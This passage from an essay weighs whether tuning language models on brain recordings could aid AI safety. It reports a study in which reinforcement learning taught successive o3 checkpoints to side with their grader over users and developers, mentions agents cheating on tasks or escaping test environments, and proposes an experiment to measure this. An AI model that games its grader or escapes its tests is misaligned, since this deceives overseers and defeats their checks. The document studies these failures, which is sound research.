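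Time is a more pressing problem. Mineault and colleagues accept the criticism that neuroscience has moved too slowly to influence AI. The computation used in AI doubles every six to ten months, much faster than the number of neurons researchers can record at once. At current rates, five years would bring about twice as many neurons recorded with electrodes and nine times as many with imaging, but 64 to 1,000 times as much computation. Mineault and colleagues reply that faster neuroscience would be worth funding even if it did little for AI safety, because it could help treat brain diseases. That is a good reason to fund recordings, but it doesn't make them more likely to be ready in time to affect AI.

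### Failures in current models

The most advanced models now show problems that the experiments with brain data were not designed to measure. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to please its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each one that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

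No published experiment appears to have tested whether training on brain data reduces this tendency, or makes agents less likely to cheat on a task or break out of a test environment. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* mentions the hope that brain-aligned models will be safer and more trustworthy, but its experiments measure linguistic competence. Xiao and colleagues used fMRI to improve reasoning, and gaze-based reward models are meant to predict which answers people prefer. A model that reasons well and predicts preferences accurately might still learn to please its grader, and might do it more effectively.

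There is also no clear reason to expect brain data to prevent reward-seeking, which grows because training rewards it. Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a model's training, so it could override what earlier brain-tuning had taught. Brain data might still have an effect by making some strategies easier to learn than others. For example, a model that represented a user's intention more clearly might learn to serve that intention more easily than it learns to work out what the grader rewards. But a model with a better understanding of other minds might also be better at working out what the grader rewards.

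Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could tune one copy of a language model on brain recordings, a second on shuffled recordings and a third on the internal activity of another language model. After confirming that only the first had become substantially more brain-like, they could give all three the same reinforcement learning and use Højmark and colleagues' method to measure, at each stage, how often each sides with the grader. That check is essential because the attempt to improve moral judgments with fMRI failed at that step. The recordings would also have to come from people doing something relevant, such as deciding whether to follow an instruction literally or do what the person giving it meant, and stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* may involve little of that.
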